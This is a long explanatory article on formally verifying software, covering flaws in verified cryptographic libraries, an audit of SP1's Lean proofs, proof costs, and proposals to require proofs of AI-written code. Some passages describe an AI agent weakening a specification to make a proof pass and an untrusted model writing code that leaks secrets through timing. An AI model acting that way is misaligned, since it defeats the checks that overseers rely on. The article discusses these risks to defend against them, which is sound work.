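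The fourth error inside the boundary was in ML-DSA, a standard for digital signatures. According to Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in Cryspen’s libcrux* (2026), a wrong definition of multiplication made the proofs for Intel's vector instructions unsound.

All four of these errors are in specifications or proofs, and the flaws that affected running programs were in unverified code, where Bhargavan had said such flaws usually are. But his statement that there were no bugs in the verified code counted modules as verified even though the build had skipped their proofs. Kobeissi also found the same types of failure in a verified cryptographic library from AWS, but the two projects differed greatly in how they documented the boundary and reran the proofs.

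#### Gaps in the translation

Kobeissi then turned to hax, Cryspen's tool for translating Rust into F*, the language of the proofs. Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* presents five purpose-written programs that translate without warnings and pass ordinary tests, even though the translation hides a possible security flaw. Three also pass full verification in F*.

In one case, a developer makes a mistake with a secret key and then tells hax to assume the key is correct. Because the assumption contradicts the code, it has the same effect as `assume(false)` but is less obvious.

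Another program concerns the cipher ChaCha20, which rotates the bits of a number by 16 places. The F* library declares the rotation function but does not define its result. Symbolic Software concludes that a program that rotated by 15 places would also verify. This is true only if φ does not specify the cipher's output. If φ required a rotation by 16 with the same undefined function, F* could not prove that a rotation by 15 gives the same result, and the proof would fail.

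The study also reports that hax does give genuine proofs for simple loops and for arithmetic with stated bounds. Its findings show why the translator and its library of assumptions belong on the boundary list, even when every proof has run.

### Omissions that recur

#### Side channels

A proof that source code is constant-time may not apply to the binary. Programmers often avoid a branch on a secret by computing

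```c
r = (a & m) | (b & ~m);
```

where m is all ones or all zeros, depending on a secret bit. If the compiler works out that m has only two possible values, it may replace this line with a branch. Bhargavan acknowledges the problem for libcrux and offers no guarantee against side channels in the compiled program.

Proving the property for the machine code itself avoids this. Verified Garbage (2026), an experimental cryptographic library written entirely by language models, consists of assembly code for six instruction sets. Lean proofs establish that the code gives the right results and runs in constant time. The proofs rely on the project's own descriptions of the processors. If a description omitted an instruction whose duration depends on its operands, such as division on some processors, code that leaked a secret through that instruction's timing could still be proved constant-time.

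#### Faults, concurrency and configuration

Most proofs assume that memory keeps its contents. Attackers can sometimes break this assumption, for instance by accessing one row of memory so often that bits flip in the next row. If a bit flip added 2³¹ to len after the header function's check, the copy would run two gigabytes too far. Only a proof that models such faults could rule this out, and LAPSE allows proofs to model them.

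A proof about a single thread also assumes that nothing else changes the data. That assumption can fail if the header function's file is in memory that another program can write to. C lets the compiler assume that no other thread interferes, so the compiled code may read len once for the check and again for the copy, although the source code appears to read it only once. An attacker who changes len between the two reads bypasses the check.

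Build settings can also make a proof inapplicable to the program that users run. When a sum overflows, Rust normally stops the program in a debug build but lets the sum wrap in a release build. The model that hax produces always treats overflow as a stop, so it matches the debug build that developers test but can be wrong about the release build unless someone proves that no overflow can occur. An attempt to prove this for the hpke-rs counter would have failed and revealed the repeated nonces.

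#### Hardness assumptions

Cryptographic proofs assume that certain mathematical problems are hard, and in 2026 AI models weakened several of these assumptions.

Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced on 5 December that their unreleased models had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms, but said the findings do not affect the post-quantum standards, which include ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that the technical head of Britain's cyber security agency confirmed the discovery is new and valid but sees no immediate threat.

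Three days earlier, the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, had urged operators of national security systems to move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought, because the NSA flagged them but still accepts a larger curve and RSA as stopgaps. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because the NSA already preferred the same alternatives in its earlier guidance. The public evidence does not settle whether 256-bit curves are broken or weakened.

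The assumptions behind the replacements have weakened too, though so far only in theory. ML-KEM and ML-DSA rely on problems about module lattices, which are regular grids of points with extra algebraic structure. In November Anthropic shared a quantum algorithm for some of these problems whose running time grows far more slowly with problem size than researchers had expected. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimates that breaking even the smallest standard version this way would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, many more than older attacks need. The group also mentions slightly faster attacks on structured lattices that run on ordinary computers. These build on OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long certain logic problems take to solve.

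None of this invalidates an existing proof. A library proved to compute an elliptic-curve function correctly still computes it correctly. A proof that a protocol is secure if the elliptic-curve problem is hard also remains correct, but it no longer shows that the protocol is secure once the problem turns out to be easy. Anyone who publishes such a proof should name the assumption and the key size so that users can tell whether a new result affects them.

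### The SP1 audit

The SP1 audit is a good model for examining a finished project because it goes through the theorems one at a time. SP1 Hypercube, by Succinct Labs, runs RISC-V programs and produces a cryptographic proof that each result is correct. In October 2025, Succinct announced Lean proofs for 62 instructions, written with the security company Nethermind. *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* (Gunton, 2026) found complete and correct proofs for 51 of them.

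SP1 records each step of a program as a row of numbers and accepts the row only if it satisfies certain equations. The theorem for addition is roughly:

if the row satisfies the equations and matches the machine state s, then SP1's next state = the next state that the Sail definition of RISC-V gives for s

The theorem shows that SP1 accepts no wrong step (soundness), but not that it accepts every correct step (completeness). It also covers only a single step. Joining the steps into a whole run requires further arguments about memory and the links between SP1's components, which the announcement listed as unproved.

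Gunton begins with the four axioms. Two are claims that a particular memory check always succeeds. They are probably true, but Lean could not evaluate the loop that would prove them. A third is the assumption that SP1's optional memory protection is off. If a user turns it on, the equations no longer force each instruction to come from the loaded program, and the theorems do not apply.

The hypotheses of each theorem come next. The theorem for JALR, the jump instruction, assumed that the computed address was divisible by 4. RISC-V first sets the address's lowest bit to zero, so a sum of 4,001 becomes 4,000, a valid target. SP1 omitted this step and tested 4,001 instead, which made its prover crash. The official RISC-V tests exposed the bug, but the theorem could not, because its hypothesis excluded every such input. An attacker might have used the bug to halt a service, though not to forge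 a result. Succinct has since fixed it.

After that discovery, a colleague of Gunton's had an AI agent list every theorem with its assumptions and compare both with the RISC-V standard. The agent's review exposed two further kinds of error:

- The theorem for SLTI, which compares a register with a constant, required the same number in the row to be both 0 and 1. A copying mistake had added the second condition, so the theorem was vacuous. The instruction itself was correct. Searching for an input that meets the assumptions, the first of the five specification tests, would have exposed the mistake.
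- The theorems for loading two or four bytes from memory compared SP1 with an instruction that loads one byte.

All six theorems about this second group of load instructions and their one-byte counterparts also depended on unfinished lemmas. Three other instructions had no theorem. An axiom report would have revealed the unfinished lemmas, but not the vacuous theorem or the wrong specifications.

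### Wording a claim of "verified"

Gunton recommends that projects state a few overall theorems instead of many small ones, record the version of every input, and have a newcomer and an AI system review a claim before its publication. A claim that software is "verified" should state:

1. the artefact and its exact version, including build settings
2. the property, in plain language, with a link to the formal theorem
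3. the assumptions, including those about inputs, configuration and hard mathematical problems
4. the shipped code that has no proof
5. the tools, libraries and models that the proof takes on trust
6. the attacker powers that φ leaves out
7. the command that reruns every proof, and the date of its last complete run

Succinct's announcement said that the partners would "formally verify the correctness of all of the core RV-64 chips", where a chip is the part of SP1 that handles a group of instructions. Based on the audit, a more precise claim would be:

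Lean proofs in the sp1-lean repository (commit e4fa1b7) cover 51 of 62 core instructions. For these, they show that any single step accepted by SP1's equations agrees with the Sail definition of RISC-V. The proofs assume that memory protection is off, that the recorded values match the machine's state, and that memory accesses and jumps stay within stated address limits. They do not show that SP1 accepts every correct step, that memory stays consistent between steps, or that the steps combine into a correct run. They rely on Lean's kernel, the Sail definition, SP1's lookup tables, and the tools that translated the equations and the definition into Lean.

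Even this version lacks part of the first item. The repository does not record which version of SP1 the equations came from, so a customer cannot tell whether the proofs apply to the release they run.

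## Deciding what to prove and when to require a proof

Every team that wants a verified product has to decide how much of it to prove. That depends on how much work it takes to write, review and update the proofs, which also determines whether it makes sense to require them for all AI-written code.

### What proofs have cost

| Project | Reported cost | Amount of proof | Left out of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
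| seL4, 2009 | About 20 person-years | 23 lines per line of C | Upkeep after the first proof |
| xv6, 2026 | 102 days for two researchers | 240 lines per line of source, or 183 per instruction | Fees for the AI models |
| GenDB-V, robust code for the TPC-H queries | $3,219 | Not comparable, as each query has its own code | The researchers' design work |
| GenDB-V, general engine | $2,833 | About 2 lines per line of Rust, including contracts | The researchers' design work |
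| 123 open-source libraries, 2026 | A few weeks | About 33 lines per instruction in one binary | Fees for the AI models and the labour of 15 named contributors |

Lines of proof are a poor guide to human effort. GenDB-V needs few lines because an SMT solver works out most of the steps. The xv6 proof is ten times as dense as seL4's, yet it took two researchers at most 204 person-days over 102 days, compared with more than 4,000 person-days for seL4.

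The dollar figures in the table come from Lao and Trummer, who spent another $2,310 on the versions in which the agent also designed the storage. The general engine has about 50,000 lines of executable code, so synthesis cost less than six cents per line. At an assumed $250,000 per person-year, seL4 cost about $575 per line. But GenDB-V's figure excludes the work of designing its specification library and verification pipeline. If that took half a person-year, the engine cost about $2.50 per line, nearly all of it for human work.

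Reading the trusted lines behind a proof also takes human time. The proofs that Chaudhuri and colleagues published about Signal's library depend on 26,000 such lines. One reviewer would need 130 hours to read them at 200 lines an hour, which is optimistic for processor definitions.

Checking a finished proof takes comparatively little time. The verified checker con-leche would need less than five minutes to check the 6.5 million lines of proof about Signal's library if it ran as fast as it did on Lean's mathematical library. Building a large proof from its source files takes much longer and may require a very powerful machine, as the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem did.

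### Forecasts and their assumptions

Many claims about saved effort compare a measured figure with an estimated one. Theorem, the company that worked with Anthropic on the library proofs, used AI to translate all 1,276 statements of the textbook *Logical Foundations* from Rocq to Lean, with proofs that the translation is correct. People spent about two days on it. Theorem estimates that the job would have taken 2.75 person-years by hand, and so reports a 350-fold speed-up. That is consistent with a year of about 250 working days, but if an expert could have done the work in one year, the speed-up would be 125-fold. The textbook's statements were also already in a formal language, so nobody had to work out what they should be.

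Forecasts for whole software collections depend on many more assumptions. Suppose somebody wants no-crash proofs for everything in Nix, a package manager whose collection has more than 100,000 packages. The 123 libraries took about 180 million lines of proof, or 1.5 million each. At that average, Nix would need some 150 billion lines. The calculation assumes that:

- **Every package has a specification.** For a package without fuzz tests, somebody has to write one and decide what counts as a failure.
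- **The packages resemble the libraries.** The xv6 proof, which covers eight cores and a stronger property, needed over five times as many lines per instruction.
- **The processor makes no difference.** The library proofs are for RISC-V, and Leip describes x86 as notably harder to model.
- **Every attempt succeeds.** The 123 libraries are only the successes.
- **Nothing is shared.** Thousands of packages use the same C library. A proof of that library that works wherever it is loaded could serve all of them.

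Sharing could cut the cost sharply, but mistakes in the other assumptions would raise it. A trial on a random sample would give much better evidence than extrapolating from the successes. For example, if an AI system proved 60 of 100 randomly chosen packages, its success rate across the collection would probably be between 50% and 70%, and the failures would show what proving the remaining packages would require.

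### Keeping a proof up to date

A proof covers one version of the code. When someone edits a function but keeps its contract, only that function needs a new proof. For instance, if an agent sped up the header function by copying eight bytes at a time, it would have to find a new loop invariant, but the proofs of the programs that call the function would still hold because they rely only on its contract.

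If the contract changes, the direction of the change determines which proofs survive:

| Change to the contract | The function's own proof | Proofs about its callers |
|---|---|---|
| It assumes less or guarantees more | Needs work | Still hold |
| It assumes more or guarantees less | Still holds | Need work |

Suppose the header function's contract no longer guarantees that the function will leave the rest of the buffer unchanged. The function's existing proof is still valid because it proves more than the new contract requires. But if a program keeps earlier fields in the same buffer, the new contract is not enough to prove that calling the function leaves them unchanged.

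Having to update proofs used to make verified software very hard to change. Updating seL4's proof for one small new feature, which changed less than 5% of the code, took about a person-year. At that rate, a project that changed as much of its code every month would need about 12 people just to keep its proof current. AI agents repaired the xv6 proofs after each change, which suggests that AI can take over most of this work.

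An agent may also repair a proof by weakening the specification φ, so the build should compare φ with an approved copy after every repair and flag any difference for human review. Proofs that rely on an SMT solver can also fail after changes that don't affect their validity. For example, renaming a variable may change the solver's search order, so that a proof that took a second now times out. Pinning the solver's version prevents failures caused by upgrades, but not those caused by edits.

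The time a proof takes also matters, because a programmer may revise the code and its specification several times in an hour, and a proof that takes days could be out of date before it is finished. A practical compromise is to run tests after each edit and require the proof only before a release.

#### Reusing proofs

Definitions are the easiest thing to reuse. One description of a processor works for every program compiled for it, and GenDB-V's SQL library works for any query that uses the features it covers. The library rejects some common features, such as window functions, which compute running totals and rankings. Someone has to define these features before anyone can prove that an engine handles them. A proof about a piece of code can be reused wherever that code is used, so the proofs of the xv6 shell build on the kernel's system-call specifications without repeating the kernel's proofs.

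Proofs written for one proof assistant normally don't work in another. Galois' *Formal Verification Has Become Essential* calls for shared foundations that would let people combine proofs across languages and tools, and for less effort on new, separate systems. Sceptics reply that a general library of proofs will help programmers less than it helps mathematicians, because nearly every theorem about a program is specific to that program. AI translation may make the separation between tools matter less. Kaashoek and Zeldovich have already moved their entire xv6 development from Rocq to Lean.

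### Choosing what to prove

A proof is most valuable when attackers can reach the code, a failure would do serious damage, and people can state the property clearly. If any of these conditions is missing, a method that takes less work is usually better.

| Artefact | Exposure | Damage | Clarity of the property | Sensible choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parser for uploaded files | Anyone can send a file | Stolen data or a hijacked server | Bounds and a step limit fit on a page | Prove both |
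| Contract that holds customers' coins | Anyone can call it | Irreversible theft | Conservation of funds is clear, plausible prices are not | Prove conservation and cap the size of trades |
| Policy for company payments | Staff and their AI agents | Unauthorised payments | Short floors and ceilings | Run a solver after every change |
| Script for an internal report | Nobody outside the company | A wrong figure | Clear, but different each time | Test it |
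| Screen layout of a notes app | Every user | Usually small | "Easy to read" has no formula | Try it out on people |

A rough calculation helps with borderline cases. Let p be the chance of a damaging attack in a year, L the loss it would cause, r the share of the risk that the proved property removes, and C the yearly cost of the proof, including upkeep. The proof pays for itself if

p × L × r > C

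If a security failure has a 2% chance of happening each year (p) and would cause a $1,000,000 loss (L), a proof that halves the expected loss (r = 50%) saves an average of $10,000 a year. If the proof costs $6,000, lasts three years and needs $3,000 of upkeep a year, its annual cost (C) is $5,000, so it is worth buying. For a four-person company that could lose only $50,000, the same proof saves $500 a year and is not worth buying. Nobody knows p accurately, but the calculation shows how much a wrong guess would matter.

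For a widely used open-source library, L is the loss to all its users, while C falls on a few maintainers who may earn nothing from it. Such a library can therefore be well worth verifying even though nobody has a commercial reason to pay for the proof.

*How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* recommends verifying browsers, where a flaw can let an attacker escape the sandbox into the user's machine, and operating systems, where a flaw can give the attacker full control. It lists three obstacles: missing tools, high costs, and the chance that nobody adopts the verified code. Old languages such as COBOL may not even have a precise definition to reason from. The risk of non-adoption is a good reason to prove properties of programs people already run, since a verified replacement only protects people who switch to it.

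A team can also gain a lot without finishing a proof. Tolmach and Klaus recount that Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's Claude Code, had Opus 5.5 formalise a software kit in Lean and sometimes TLA+. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of changes that fixed bugs, including some that depended on the timing of events. Tolmach and Klaus add that a formal model can later serve as a reference for fuzzing and regression tests.

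Theorem has proposed an intermediate method called fractional proof decomposition. It combines tests of a general property with partial evaluation, which computes in advance whatever does not depend on the unknown inputs. In ordinary random testing, a bug that affects one input in a billion takes a thousand times as many tests to find as one that affects one in a million. Theorem reports that the work its method requires grows only with the logarithm of a bug's rarity, so the rarer bug would take about 1.5 times as much work to find as the more common one.

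### Proposals to require proofs

Anthropic argues that because AI can easily find and exploit bugs, the usual defences against cyberattacks are no longer enough, and people need ways to prove that code has no bugs. Some researchers go further and want people to run the output of powerful AI systems only if it comes with a proof.

In *Provably safe systems* (2023), the best-known proposal of this kind, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro suggest having powerful AI systems write both programs and proofs, and building hardware that runs a program only if there is a valid proof that the program meets its specification. This would extend proof-carrying code from one operating-system kernel to much of the world's computing. People would not have to understand or trust the AI system, because even a superintelligent one cannot prove a false statement in a sound logic.

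*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 paper by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio and others, including Tegmark and Omohundro, extends the idea to AI systems that act in the world. Its approach requires a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings, and the specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a certificate that the system meets the specification according to the model. The certificate may give an upper limit on the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out.

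Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) backed this approach with £59 million through its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple designed. The programme set out to build a "gatekeeper" that checks the actions of a more capable but untrusted AI system before they reach something important, such as an electricity grid.

Secure program synthesis has a narrower aim. An AI system produces the software, its specification and the proof, and people control the result by adding required properties until they are happy with it. A smaller, more predictable model could help them state the properties while a powerful, untrusted model writes the code and proofs. If this worked for all software, it would matter much less whether the powerful model was trustworthy, because it could deliver only programs with the required properties.

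### Objections and replies

#### Everyday software has no clear specification

Verification researchers have favoured voting systems, chips and trading software, where people largely agree on what the system must do. A notes app or a video-call service is harder to verify, because nobody has a formal definition of features such as good search results, and because such programs depend on payment companies, databases and other services that somebody would have to model.

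Supporters reply that a specification can be partial. The designers of a notes app can prove that only a note's owner can read it and that no file makes the app crash, and still be free to change the rest. Keles expects people to build their systems around the components that can be verified. A specification is also useful documentation, because a proof fails when the code no longer matches it.

This reply supports proving chosen properties but weakens the case for a general requirement. A proof that a program returns some number would satisfy a rule that said only "AI-written code needs a proof." A workable rule would have to name the properties to prove for each kind of software, such as memory safety and a step limit for programs that read untrusted files.

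#### The physical world resists exact models

In a 2024 critique, Andrew Dickson argued that proofs give strong guarantees about symbols but not about the physical world. Models of the world are simplified, and nobody can measure its starting state exactly. For example, nobody has the model of the human body needed to prove that a new molecule is harmless. A physical device may also differ from its description, so a buyer has to inspect it, whereas anyone can download a software proof and recheck it. Dickson also doubted that AI would improve formal methods enough before becoming dangerous.

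Engineers can allow for imprecise measurements by using cautious models. Suppose a robot arm must stop before it touches a person. If its sensor may be wrong by up to 2 cm and the arm needs 10 cm to stop, the controller can brake whenever the measured distance falls to 12 cm. A proof that the controller brakes in time then holds for every movement, provided that both figures are right and the sensor is never late.

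Progress since 2024 has weakened Dickson's doubts about AI-written proofs of software, but it has not made the human body easier to model. Requiring a proof is therefore much more realistic for code and simple machines than for the effects of a molecule or a persuasive message.

#### Proofs of mathematics may not carry over to software

Critics point out that verifying software differs from proving mathematical theorems, though AI companies that began with mathematics often assume that the same systems will be good at both. A mathematical theorem is usually short and rests on standard definitions, but its proof may need an original idea. Software proofs tend to consist of elementary steps, but the statement being proved may involve an entire codebase, and keeping track of thousands of intermediate results is a skill in itself.

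*Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) notes that the machine-checked proof of the Feit–Thompson theorem, a major result about finite groups, took six years and about 150,000 lines of Rocq. The xv6 proof is more than ten times as long and was written by agents, so AI systems can handle proofs of this size. It is less certain whether they can keep up with software that changes every day.

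#### A hostile author can do harm that the specification never mentions

Ordinary bugs are accidents, but an untrusted model might look for behaviour that φ doesn't rule out. If φ specifies only the header function's results, for instance, the model could deliberately write the function so that its running time reveals a secret.

One remedy is to specify behaviour so tightly that every permitted program does the same thing, which leaves only the implementation to the model. This is feasible for a parser or a payment routine, and designers could specify less sensitive parts, such as screen layout, less tightly. But layout can also affect security if a misleading button leads a user to approve a payment.

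A sandbox reduces the remaining risks. If the code has no network or file access, it can do harm only through its results and its use of time and memory. A fixed delay before each reply can hide small differences in running time. These measures don't prevent people from misusing correct software, so a criminal could still use a verified encryption routine to lock a hospital's files.

### Official requirements

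Several standards give weight to formal methods, but they treat AI-written code like any other code. Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating security products, has seven assurance levels. The highest requires a formal model of the security policy and a proof that the high-level design corresponds to a formal specification. It does not require a machine-checked proof of the source code, so seL4's proof goes further in that respect.

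In aviation, the supplement DO-333 to the software standard DO-178C lets manufacturers use formal analysis in place of some reviews and tests. They must show that the method is sound and still test the compiled program on the target hardware. This arrangement would suit AI-written code too, because it gives developers a reason to supply proofs where proofs work without requiring them everywhere.

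Governments have mostly encouraged formal methods rather than required them. *Back to the Building Blocks*, a non-binding report published by the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director in February 2024, recommended them alongside memory-safe languages. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, whose main obligations apply from December 2027, bars manufacturers from selling digital products with known exploitable vulnerabilities. It does not require a formal proof, although a manufacturer could include one in the required technical documentation.
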